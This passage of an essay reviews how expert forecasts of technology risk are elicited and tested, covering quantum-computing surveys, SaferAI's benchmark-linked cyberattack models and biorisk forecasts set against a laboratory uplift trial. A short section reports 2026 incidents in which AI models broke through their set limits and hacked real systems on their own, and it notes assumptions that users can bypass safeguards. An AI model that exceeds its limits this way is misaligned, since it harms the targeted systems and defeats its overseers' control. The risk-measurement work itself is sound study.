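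The averages for the next ten years rose from 19% and 34% in the 2024 edition to 28% and 49% in the March 2026 edition. The organisers use the same bins each time, so the rise is informative even though the two ranges overlap. Part of it would have happened anyway, because each edition's ten-year period ends later than the previous one's.

The panel also shrank, from 32 people to 26, and sceptics may have been the ones who left. The arithmetic limits how much this could matter. Suppose the 26 had all taken part in 2024 and kept their old answers, and the six who left had all answered close to zero. The averages would then have risen to at most:

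19% × 32/26 = 23%

34% × 32/26 = 42%

Departures alone therefore cannot explain the figures of 28% and 49%. Some of the remaining experts must have raised their estimates, or the newcomers must have been more optimistic than the people they replaced. The organisers could settle this by publishing the averages for the experts who answered in both years.

The latest panel includes no respondents in China, which has one of the world's largest quantum research programmes, so the averages may not reflect what researchers in Chinese laboratories know about their own progress. This matters more for quantum computing than for wind power, because a government that could break encryption would have good reason to keep that secret.

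New calculations can also make a survey out of date before the next edition. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring such a number in eight hours would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In May 2025, after the 2024 edition had come out, Gidney estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in under a week. The new estimate may be one reason the averages rose. A machine that needs a week would fail the survey's 24-hour test, but it would still concern anyone whose secrets have to last for years. An expert who considered only the twentyfold reduction in qubits would have missed the longer running time.

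It's too early to score the ten-year forecasts. The earliest five-year forecasts, made in 2019, expired before anyone had built such a machine, but that outcome was easy to predict because nobody was close. In the meantime, analysts could ask the same specialists for shorter-term forecasts, such as the error rate of the best machine next year or the number of qubits in the next published estimate. Comparing their answers with the results would at least show whose ranges are too narrow.

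### No history, and no AI

All of these forecasts had existing data to build on, such as decades of prices for wind turbines and solar panels, or qubit counts and error rates for quantum computers. The 1,000-atom machine has no price history. Wright's law could help estimate how much later machines would cost relative to the first. A hundred machines is 6.6 doublings, so with a learning rate of 20% the hundredth would cost about 23% as much as the first. At 10% it would cost about half as much, and at 30% about 9%. An analyst could borrow a learning rate from similar instruments, but the formula can't predict what the first machine would cost or when somebody will build it.

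In none of the studies were the experts told to assume that AI would supply the research labour. Wright's law can account for AI that only helps factories make more units, because extra production moves costs further along the same curve. If AI also finds better designs before anyone builds the extra units, costs could fall faster than the curve predicts. An analyst cannot tell from past data how much faster, and would have to ask which parts of the work AI would speed up, as in the calculation that splits a project into thinking, experiments, construction and approval.

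The closest precedent for asking experts to assume advanced AI is RAND's 1964 weapons panel. Its members estimated when each weapon would be ready if work continued as before, and when under a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, they expected a crash programme to cut the remaining time by at least half. When the panel instead had to give a single date, and so had to guess whether a crash programme would happen, its precision typically fell by 30%. Experts who must forecast the arrival of a million AI workers as well as the chemistry will probably disagree more about the date than experts who are told what to assume.

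## Cyber offence: splitting an attack into estimable steps

Analysts of AI-enabled cyberattacks also tell their experts which AI to assume, but they don't have to ask for one overall number. The yearly damage from a type of attack depends on how many criminals try it, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much each victim loses. Hardly anyone knows about all four, so an analyst can ask about each one separately and multiply the answers:

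yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The split also helps people decide how to respond. If AI mainly brings in new attackers, the police may be able to deter some of them. If it mainly makes each attempt more likely to work, companies need better defences.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring risks from AI, published one of the first systematic attempts in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine types of attack.

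### Six steps

SaferAI first chose nine attack scenarios to model, out of 560 possible combinations of its categories of attacker, target and method. They range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state stealing missile designs. The team favoured attacks that already happen often, so the scenarios may leave out attacks that AI makes possible for the first time.

In the second step, the team modelled each scenario using the four factors. Success is the most complicated factor, so the team split it into stages that must all work. Narrow stages are easier to judge and to match with a test of AI's abilities. But a specialist may know how often a well-funded state gets into a network without being able to list every way in, and any list will leave some out. Experts may also picture different routes, and their combined answers would then describe an attack that couldn't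 happen. SaferAI therefore stops splitting once an expert can estimate a stage, and leaves out stages that an attacker could skip.

Third, the team estimated each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. In one scenario, criminals use ransomware to lock the data of small and medium-sized firms and demand payment. The team started from about 700 groups that use ransomware supplied by larger gangs, then narrowed them down by skill, target and method. That left about 10 groups, with a 90% range of 1 to 40, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year. The team got the lower bound of 1 group by multiplying together low values for several of the shares used in the narrowing. Those shares are unlikely to all be low at once, so the range of 1 to 40 may well be too wide, although experts rarely give ranges that are too wide.

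SaferAI also tested whether a reviewer would catch mistakes in these baselines. It falsified three of twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, then sent all twelve to a security expert, who objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test used only one reviewer, and accidental errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

The fourth step was to choose a measure of AI ability for each factor. SaferAI used two benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for testing AI models. Cybench consists of puzzles from security competitions and includes the time the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to report.

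Fifth, experts estimated how AI would change each factor. SaferAI showed them a benchmark task and asked them to assume it was the hardest a model could solve, meaning that the model would succeed at that task and easier ones more than nine times out of ten and usually fail at harder ones. The experts then gave the factor's new value by answering the four IDEA questions. By repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, SaferAI could link benchmark results to estimates of damage, including for AI that did not exist yet. The sixth step was to combine all the answers.

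### Multiplying the answers

Suppose 20 groups each make 50 attempts a year at an attack with three stages. One expert estimates how a given AI model would change the numbers, all of which are invented here:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 |
| Chance that stage 1 works | 50% | 60% |
| Chance that stage 2 works, if stage 1 did | 40% | 50% |
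| Chance that stage 3 works, if stage 2 did | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 |

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the chances for the stages:

P(success) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2)

The vertical bar means "given that". An expert who judges stage 3 assumes the attacker has already reached that stage, so the calculation doesn't count earlier failures twice. Here the chance of success rises from 10% to 15%, and the yearly damage rises about 2.5 times, from $20 million to $49.5 million, although no single input rose by more than a quarter.

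The experts give ranges, so SaferAI fits a curve to each answer. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1. For counts and sums of money it uses a related curve called the PERT distribution. If the lowest possible value is a, the most likely is m and the highest is b, then:

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

A computer then simulates the attack many times. In each run it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values together.

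Taking all the estimates in a run from one expert preserves that person's optimism or pessimism. Mixing experts' answers within a run would hide how much they disagree. Suppose one expert thinks AI will leave three factors unchanged, and another thinks it will double all three. With one expert per run, damage stays the same in half the runs and rises eightfold in the other half, so the average is 4.5 times the original damage. If the computer mixed their answers within each run, the average would be only 3.4 times, and the eightfold rise would appear in one run out of eight.

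### A pilot that split in two

SaferAI had tried the approach on a single stage in March 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a criminal group was to develop and deploy working malware (malicious software) against a large company. The 25% baseline in the earlier uplift example comes from this study, which took it from professional forecasters.

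The organisers invited 20 experts, and seven finished the two-hour online workshop. The organisers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question. The experts spent about 15 minutes on each of five Cybench puzzles, which the fastest human teams had solved in 7 minutes to five and a half hours. They estimated that the AI models of the time would raise the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

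That last range is wide mostly because the organisers split the experts into two discussion groups, which reached opposite conclusions. One group thought that an AI that could solve such puzzles would help criminals a great deal, because many of them have limited skills. The other argued that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware development is "messy" and involves many connected problems.

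The fourth puzzle had taken the fastest team about four hours. For an AI that could solve it, the first group's final answers were 55%, 60% and 60%, and the second group's were 33% and 33%. The average is 48%, which none of the five believed. The gap between the groups' averages also grew during discussion, from 18 percentage points to 25. With so few people this could be chance, but it's a good reason to let separate groups hear each other's arguments before anyone gives a final answer.

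The participants also asked how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Experts had assumed different answers. The later rule of nine successes out of ten settled the last question.

### Nine experts, fifty estimates

For the main study, SaferAI approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. They considered only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. In each of two rounds, every expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each of these 50 estimates involved the four IDEA questions, so an expert gave about 200 numbers a round. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the rounds.

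The experts agreed more closely on probabilities than on the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage. They also disagreed more about these quantities as the assumed AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a stage already works 70% of the time, AI can make it at most 1.43 times as likely to work, but the number of groups could rise tenfold.

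The experts' reasons suggest that they also disagreed about how criminals behave. Some thought that the need for reputation and trust keeps newcomers out of ransomware more than a lack of technical skill does. One gang, for example, had asked new partners to deposit one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone in places with weak law enforcement. AI could save a group a lot of technical work, but the group might not want to attack more often if doing so would attract attention. Several experts also doubted that an AI with strong coding skills would be much better at negotiating a ransom. Criminologists and professional negotiators might know more about these points than security engineers.

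SaferAI also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, it correlated the width of their ranges with the distance between their best guesses and the group's average. The correlations averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08, which is almost no relationship, to 0.8, which is a strong tendency to give wider ranges when further from the group.

A low correlation may mean that the expert is overconfident or that they know something the others don't. For example, if only one chemist understands why microscope tips wear out, that chemist should be confident and far from the average. Murray and colleagues accept that the measure doesn't show who is accurate, since the whole group could be wrong.

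One expert estimated one factor at a third of its baseline value, which may have been a slip. Another gave the same value for a factor at all five levels of AI ability, possibly from fatigue or because they believed puzzle-solving makes no difference to that factor.

### Seven scenarios out of nine

With the AI of late 2025, expected damage exceeded the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and rose most for amateur invoice fraud. The estimates were higher still for AI that could solve every benchmark task in the study.

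Only one of the nine scenarios had human estimates, though. For the other eight, a language model simulated the experts, so the "seven out of nine" result mostly reflects the model's estimates of cyber risk rather than those of specialists.

The two scenarios in which AI appeared to reduce damage were espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. The language model's reasons were that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. SaferAI also found a statistical cause. An estimate's average can fall when its range narrows, even if its most likely value stays the same. For example, a baseline with a most likely value of 10 and a range of 1 to 40 has a PERT average of 13.5. If the new estimate keeps 10 as the most likely value but runs only from 5 to 15, the average drops to 10, which is about a quarter lower.

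Some evidence also points against the fall in espionage. The methodology paper cites Anthropic's November 2025 report on what the company called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. One campaign can't show that AI made the spies more effective, but at least one group evidently thought the tools were worth using.

### From puzzles to real attacks

The pilot's two groups had disagreed about whether success on a benchmark carries over to real attacks, and the larger study did not settle this. Estimates rose more steeply with performance on BountyBench, which uses real flaws, than with performance on Cybench. Experts may have found BountyBench more relevant, or its five tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the experts had to guess from technical tasks how well an AI would handle a ransom negotiation.

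SaferAI defends its use of benchmarks on the grounds that they are cheap and repeatable, and that experts can use them to think about future AI. An experiment that compares attackers with and without AI measures uplift more directly, but only for models that already exist, and nobody can run one on a leading state's best hackers. This is a good argument for using benchmarks to assess future AI. For present-day AI, an experiment would be better where possible, and Murray and colleagues recommended such experiments after the pilot.

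The "hardest task" question also assumes that AI models find tasks difficult in the same order as the ranking, but they don't. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI used came from a model that had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. To turn this into one level, SaferAI added the ranks, which gives 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, the largest such total below 113, so SaferAI treated the model as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. An expert might judge this model very differently from one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and no others.

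The rule of nine successes out of ten may also understate what attackers can do, because they can try again after a failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the leading models of late 2025, solved about 99% of the easy Cybench puzzles but only half of the medium ones, so under a strict reading of the rule, it gets no credit for the medium ones. The 50% average doesn't show how much retrying would help. If the model has an independent 50% chance on each try at a medium puzzle, at least one of four tries will work 94% of the time. If it always solves the same half of the medium puzzles and never the other half, retrying won't help.

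### Errors along the chain

In the ransomware scenario, five of the stages had baseline chances of 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%, which multiply to 11%. If an expert overestimates each chance by a tenth of its true value, the product is 1.1⁵, or 1.61, times the true figure, and the 11% becomes almost 18%. If the errors are the same size but some are too high and others too low, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by about 24%. Long chains of estimates are therefore least reliable when one mistaken belief, such as too much faith in AI, affects every step.

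Errors in different factors can also cancel. SaferAI derived one estimate of the number of attempts from the number of successes, which it put at roughly 35 a year for a group of ten people. Dividing by a 10% chance of success gave 350 attempts. If the true chance were 20%, this method would give 175 attempts, and multiplying the two would still give 35 successes. But SaferAI gave more weight to an estimate of how many attacks such a group could realistically manage, and with that estimate, an error in the chance of success would not automatically cancel.

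Some of the model's known simplifications make its results too high and others make them too low, and nobody knows whether these biases balance. The results are pushed up because the model ignores how defenders might respond, which SaferAI justifies by expecting attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The model also assumes that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards, which SaferAI justifies by pointing to reports that determined users can still do so with leading models. In the other direction, the model leaves out new attackers who might join because success has become more likely, and it probably underestimates rare, very large losses.

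An expert who gives one overall figure can make all the same mistakes without anyone noticing. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing every number lets critics find exactly where they disagree. A critic who thinks the number of groups should be 30 instead of 10 can change it and see that the estimated damage triples.

### How much weight can nine people bear?

SaferAI used fewer experts and asked far more questions than the IDEA guide recommends. It chose its nine experts from those it could reach, so they may not represent the field.

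With so few experts, one extreme answer can also dominate the average, and something like this may have happened here. In the human estimates, the average damage with AI was above the middle half of the simulated results, so a minority of very high values pulled it up. The median and each expert's separate result are therefore worth checking before using the average.

SaferAI replies that few people know both AI and cybercrime well, and that a structured procedure with several experts limits the effect of individual biases. It also advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and suggests using the estimates to compare risks and set priorities. But comparing scenarios also requires good estimates for each one, and human experts supplied them for only one scenario. The panel's results are more useful within that scenario, where the experts disagreed most about the number of attackers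 and the damage. Data from the police and insurers might narrow those disagreements more than adding a tenth expert to the panel would.

Experts are still scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants thought that meaningful estimates require people with deep knowledge of both a risk and AI development, and that such people are rare. They suggested professional forecasters as a partial substitute. SaferAI's questions already reduce the problem somewhat because they specify what the AI can do, so security experts don't have to predict AI progress.

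### What 2026 allows one to check

AI has moved well past the level that SaferAI used for late 2025. To calculate damage at that time from the human estimates, SaferAI set Cybench ability at a puzzle that the fastest team solved in 11 minutes. The BountyBench setting was already out of date, because the public results did not include newer models. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could usually complete three-hour software tasks. Software tasks differ from security puzzles, but the gap between 11 minutes and three hours is large. The panel's estimates for the harder tasks, where the experts disagreed most, are therefore a better starting point for anyone using the ransomware model now.

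New evidence also bears on whether AI can do more than solve isolated puzzles. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which leading AI models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute published reports on them. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the incidents showed that AI could hack autonomously from start to finish.

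This weakens the argument of the pilot's more sceptical group, because a complete attack involves the connected problems that the group thought AI would struggle with. But the incidents don't show how often such attacks succeed, since nobody counted the failures and some of the incidents happened during the developers' own tests. They also don't show how many criminals would use the same models, or how much those criminals would earn. The published accounts are hard to compare because they vary in detail and rigour.

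A reported rise in AI-assisted attacks can't confirm the model by itself. In the invented example, successful attacks rise from 100 to 225 a year. The same increase would appear if the number of groups had grown 2.25-fold and AI had helped none of them. It could also appear if victims had become more willing to report attacks. To test the model's factors, an analyst would need the number of attacks per group, the share that fail and the average loss. Security companies that block attacks see some of the failures and could supply part of this data.

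Murray and colleagues say such data could test a prediction from one of their models, that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, there will be a substantial rise, per criminal group, in attacks that both lock and steal a victim's data. They expect the rise to be large enough for security analysts to see. But it would be hard to attribute it to a particular AI model, because AI and crime are both changing quickly. They therefore also plan to register predictions before experiments that measure uplift, which would be a cleaner test.

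### Bigger panels, broader questions

Later studies have asked many more people, but about much broader risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from "weapons & cyberattacks" above 10%, even if people take practical steps to reduce the risk. Their forecasts for a world without such steps covered the next five years. Examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

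It's hard to tell what this means for cyberattacks, because the category combines them with weapons and the two examples of catastrophe are very different. Estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime already run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so an expert could give a high probability by attributing much of the existing crime to AI, without expecting any new disaster. If the organisers had split the question as SaferAI does, readers could tell which kind of catastrophe the experts had in mind.

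Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Respondents ranked misuse of AI by adversaries as the top threat, with 72% placing it in their top three. They considered AI promising for cyber defence but expected it to favour attackers first. They named speed of response as the biggest weakness in defending against AI threats.

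The respondents agree with SaferAI that attackers will benefit sooner than defenders, which gives some support for leaving defenders' responses out of a model that covers a single year. But we can't infer from this how long the attackers' lead will last. A yearly estimate that ignores defence could be much too high if the lead lasts three months, though the omission hardly matters if it lasts three years. An analyst could ask some of the same practitioners for 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the length of the lead, separately for small and large firms.

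## Biology: conditional forecasts and a trial that tested them

SaferAI had no experiment against which to check its security experts' answers, but researchers have run one for forecasts in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked two panels how language models might affect the risk of an epidemic, and the second panel also predicted the result of a laboratory trial before it was known.

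### One epidemic, thirteen conditions

The institute published its first study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, in July 2025. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists who had done well in forecasting tournaments. About three-quarters of the experts reported expertise in laboratory biology, so this panel included the bench scientists that LEAP's survey on science lacked.

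In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about AI, each a result that language models might achieve on a particular evaluation in the first quarter of 2026. As in SaferAI's study, the experts therefore didn't have to predict AI progress. The gap of about two years left time for somebody to misuse the new ability.

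One assumption participants had to make was that an AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test is a set of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong.

| Assumption about AI | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| It matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| It enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus | 1.25% |
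| The same, with safeguards and screening in place | 0.4% |

The chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% if the yearly risk stayed at 0.3%, and about 14% if it stayed at 1.5%. The institute describes the generalist forecasters' answers as similar.

The experts disagreed widely, which these medians don't show. The institute's chart shows how uncertain each median is, but not how far apart the experts were. The institute's second panel answered almost the same question and also had a median of 0.3%. A quarter of that panel gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more, at least 200 times as much. An expert who started at 0.005% and multiplied it by five would reach only 0.025%, still far below the starting figure of an expert at 1%. The wording may also matter, since answers in the institute's 2023 survey on extinction were far lower when people gave them in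 the form "1 in X".

### Do the answers fit together?

The overall risk already includes the chance that AI will pass the test:

overall risk = P(pass) × risk if it passes + P(no pass) × risk if it doesn't

Suppose one expert gave both median answers, a 0.3% risk overall and a 1.5% risk if AI passes. The risk without a pass cannot be negative, so this expert must put the chance of a pass by early 2026 at no more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. If the expert puts it at 10%, the risk without a pass must be about 0.17%. The expert then believes the risk is nine times as high with a pass as without one, although the published figures suggest a factor of five.

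An AI that lets half of all non-experts make an influenza virus would surely be more dangerous than one that answers questions as well as a good team, yet the experts' median risk for it was lower, at 1.25%. The difference is small, and a group's medians can be inconsistent even when each person's answers are consistent. But it suggests that the experts were expressing a general sense that the risk would be several times higher, and that the figures aren't a reliable way to rank one capability against another.

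The last row assumes that the most capable models stay closed, that their makers guard against users who try to bypass the safeguards, and that companies selling synthetic DNA must screen customers and orders. Together these measures removed about 90% of the increase. Biologists know how DNA companies work, but most don't specialize in protecting AI models, so an analyst could ask AI security researchers how often the safeguards would fail.

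### A threshold that AI crossed within months

Most experts thought the capabilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median participant expected AI to match the best team of virologists after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to current models and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the team by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second threshold, on long written answers about biological threats.

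Within months of the survey, the forecast had therefore proved to be off by more than four years. Justen (2025) reports in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that, on the text-only part of the test, the top score more than quadrupled between November 2022 and April 2025, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists.

An expert who still agreed with the conditional forecast should have raised their estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%. The second panel answered after the institute had published o3's result, and its median was still 0.3%. The panels were different, and some members of the second may not have heard the news. Experts may also have thought passing the test mattered less once a real model had done it. A biologist who imagines an AI that matches top virologists may picture one that can do everything a virologist does, but o3 had only answered questions.

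### Building the number from its parts

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes a different route to a similar number. The report, published by the AI policy institute GovAI, considers only deliberate attacks by one person or a very small group. Like SaferAI, Righetti splits the event into factors and multiplies them:

yearly chance of an epidemic = people × share able to make a virus × share not stopped × share who try × chance that it spreads

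A sixth factor is the number of deaths. Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for biologists with doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. The evidence comes from past bioterrorism cases, interviews, a forecasting survey and reference classes. Reference classes are sets of comparable events from other fields, which help when the event itself has never happened.

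In the main AI scenario, a randomized trial shows that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. AI also helps attackers plan. Righetti's yearly probability rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each.

| | Forecasting Research Institute | GovAI |
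|---|---|---|
| Who judged | 46 experts and 22 forecasters | One author, with 11 reviewers |
| Event | Any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | An epidemic from an attack by one person or a very small group |
| Assumed AI | Matches the best virology team on a test | Enables 10% more graduates to make a virus, and helps with planning |
| Risk without that AI | 0.3% (includes the chance that it arrives) | 0.15% |
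| Risk with it | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Route | One overall judgment for each condition | Six factors multiplied together |

The similar results are only modest support for either study, because the events and assumptions differ and the institute helped Righetti run a survey. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, but reviewers can easily become anchored to an author's estimates. Righetti's 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the risk with AI also includes the median estimate for a world without the AI.

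Righetti's model lets readers use an online calculator to change any factor they dispute. It assumes that AI would double the share of capable graduates who try to make a virus in a given year, from 0.03 per million to 0.06. This assumption deserves attention because no test of an AI's abilities can show whether more people would want to attack. The institute's overall question covers willingness to attack and every other influence, including ones that Righetti's model omits, but readers can't see how the experts weighed them.

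The two routes also differ in what researchers can check. A 2028 without an epidemic would be almost equally likely whether the true risk was 0.3% or 1.5%, so it would hardly help them tell which estimate was right. But they can directly measure the share of graduates who can do the laboratory work with and without AI.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and Righetti was one of its senior authors. Earlier attempts had been very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) compared ten novices, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

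Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group, then up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

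The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together, these tasks stand in for the work of building a virus. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Outcome | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
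| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

Five people completed all three core tasks with the internet alone, and four did so with AI. The difference is far from statistically significant. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal.

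With such small numbers, the trial could also have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. At the upper end, the rate would rise from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase of more than ten percentage points. On this measure alone, the trial cannot quite exclude an increase as large as the one in Righetti's scenario. However, the tasks were easier than making influenza, and participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials.

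The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they found, they estimate the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

### Signs of help at single steps

The other outcomes favour AI slightly. The difference in cell culture narrowly missed statistical significance in the full group (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a difference that would be significant if it were the only comparison. But Hong and colleagues made several comparisons, and excluding participants who attended fewer sessions can upset the balance that random assignment creates.

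When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because the steps come in sequence and someone who gets started early is also counted at many of the later ones.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help with individual steps. A very large effect on the whole sequence is unlikely, but the trial was too small to show whether there was a moderate one.

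Between the second and eighth weeks, novices with AI came to think that it helped them less, while novices without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, the only task for which the researchers tested this.

### What the forecasters expected

While Active Site was running the trial, it asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Each predicted what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

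| Median forecast | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest, but none of Parry and colleagues' four comparisons between groups was statistically significant. When they repeatedly resampled the respondents, the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples, so there is a fair chance that the groups in a new panel would rank differently. Seventeen virologists are too few to show that virologists in general are poor at these forecasts.

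Chance could explain some of the forecasting errors but not others. If 12% of such novices could finish with the internet alone, a group of 76 would still produce five or fewer finishers about 9% of the time, so the whole panel's 12% forecast may have been about right. But if 27% could finish with AI, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer finishers only about once in a million trials. Even if the rate were the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen only about once in 280 trials.

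The virologists made a different mistake from the rest of the panel. They greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed without any AI, putting the figure at almost a third. They expected AI to add 10 points, close to the superforecasters' 8, but a smaller improvement in relative terms. People who have done something for twenty years may forget how many ways a beginner can get it wrong. Instructors who teach laboratory courses to first-year students might have given a better estimate.

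But the trial's planners also expected too much, even after consulting experts and running a pilot, so the mistake is evidently easy to make. They made the opposite mistake about cell culture, which they expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually pick up by working beside someone skilled. More than half of the internet group managed it. A single overall forecast would have hidden this second error, which matters for judging where AI could help.

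### From 0.3% to 0.2%

Parry and colleagues also asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

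There are good reasons for such a small change, even though most of them had been surprised. The trial tested 2025 models, while the question was about 2028. The definition of "human-caused" also covers laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. People's predictions about the trial were also only loosely related to their estimates of the risk. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best started with a median estimate of 0.18%, not far below everyone else's, and ended at 0.10%.

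The panel's answers were much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing the trial result and each other's forecasts increased agreement. Because respondents saw both, nobody can tell how much of the change came from learning the result and how much from moving towards their colleagues' forecasts.

The researchers also asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the panel's median risk estimate would be 0.7%, about twice its starting estimate of 0.3%. If half of the participants succeeded at the core tasks, the estimate would be 1.3%. Multiplying success by ten multiplies the estimated risk by only about four, so the panel treats laboratory skill as a real obstacle to causing an epidemic, but not the only one.

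The panel originally expected a 27% success rate with the AI of 2025 and put the risk at 0.3%. Puzzlingly, its risk estimate more than doubled when it was asked to imagine a 25% rate with the AI of 2026. Some of the increase makes sense, because a jump from 5% to 25% in one year would suggest that AI was improving fast. But people may also give more extreme answers when a question contains a striking number.

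The panel's median forecast for a real repeat of the trial was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the respondents gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a difference of about one person in a group of 77.

### Too little on paper, too much in the laboratory

The two panels were wrong in opposite directions. The first expected AI to take at least five more years to match virologists on a written test, but it took months. The second expected AI to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, but the trial found no such effect.

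The first error is about AI progress, which biologists have no special ability to predict. It fits the pattern in the 2022 tournament, where experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and in the National Academies report that AI-designed viruses soon made outdated. OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists only after the experts had answered, so nobody could have shown them its result beforehand. People who follow AI closely would be a better source for the date, as with the molecular machine. Once a model passes the test, an analyst can also ask the experts whether they still stand by the risk they gave for that case.

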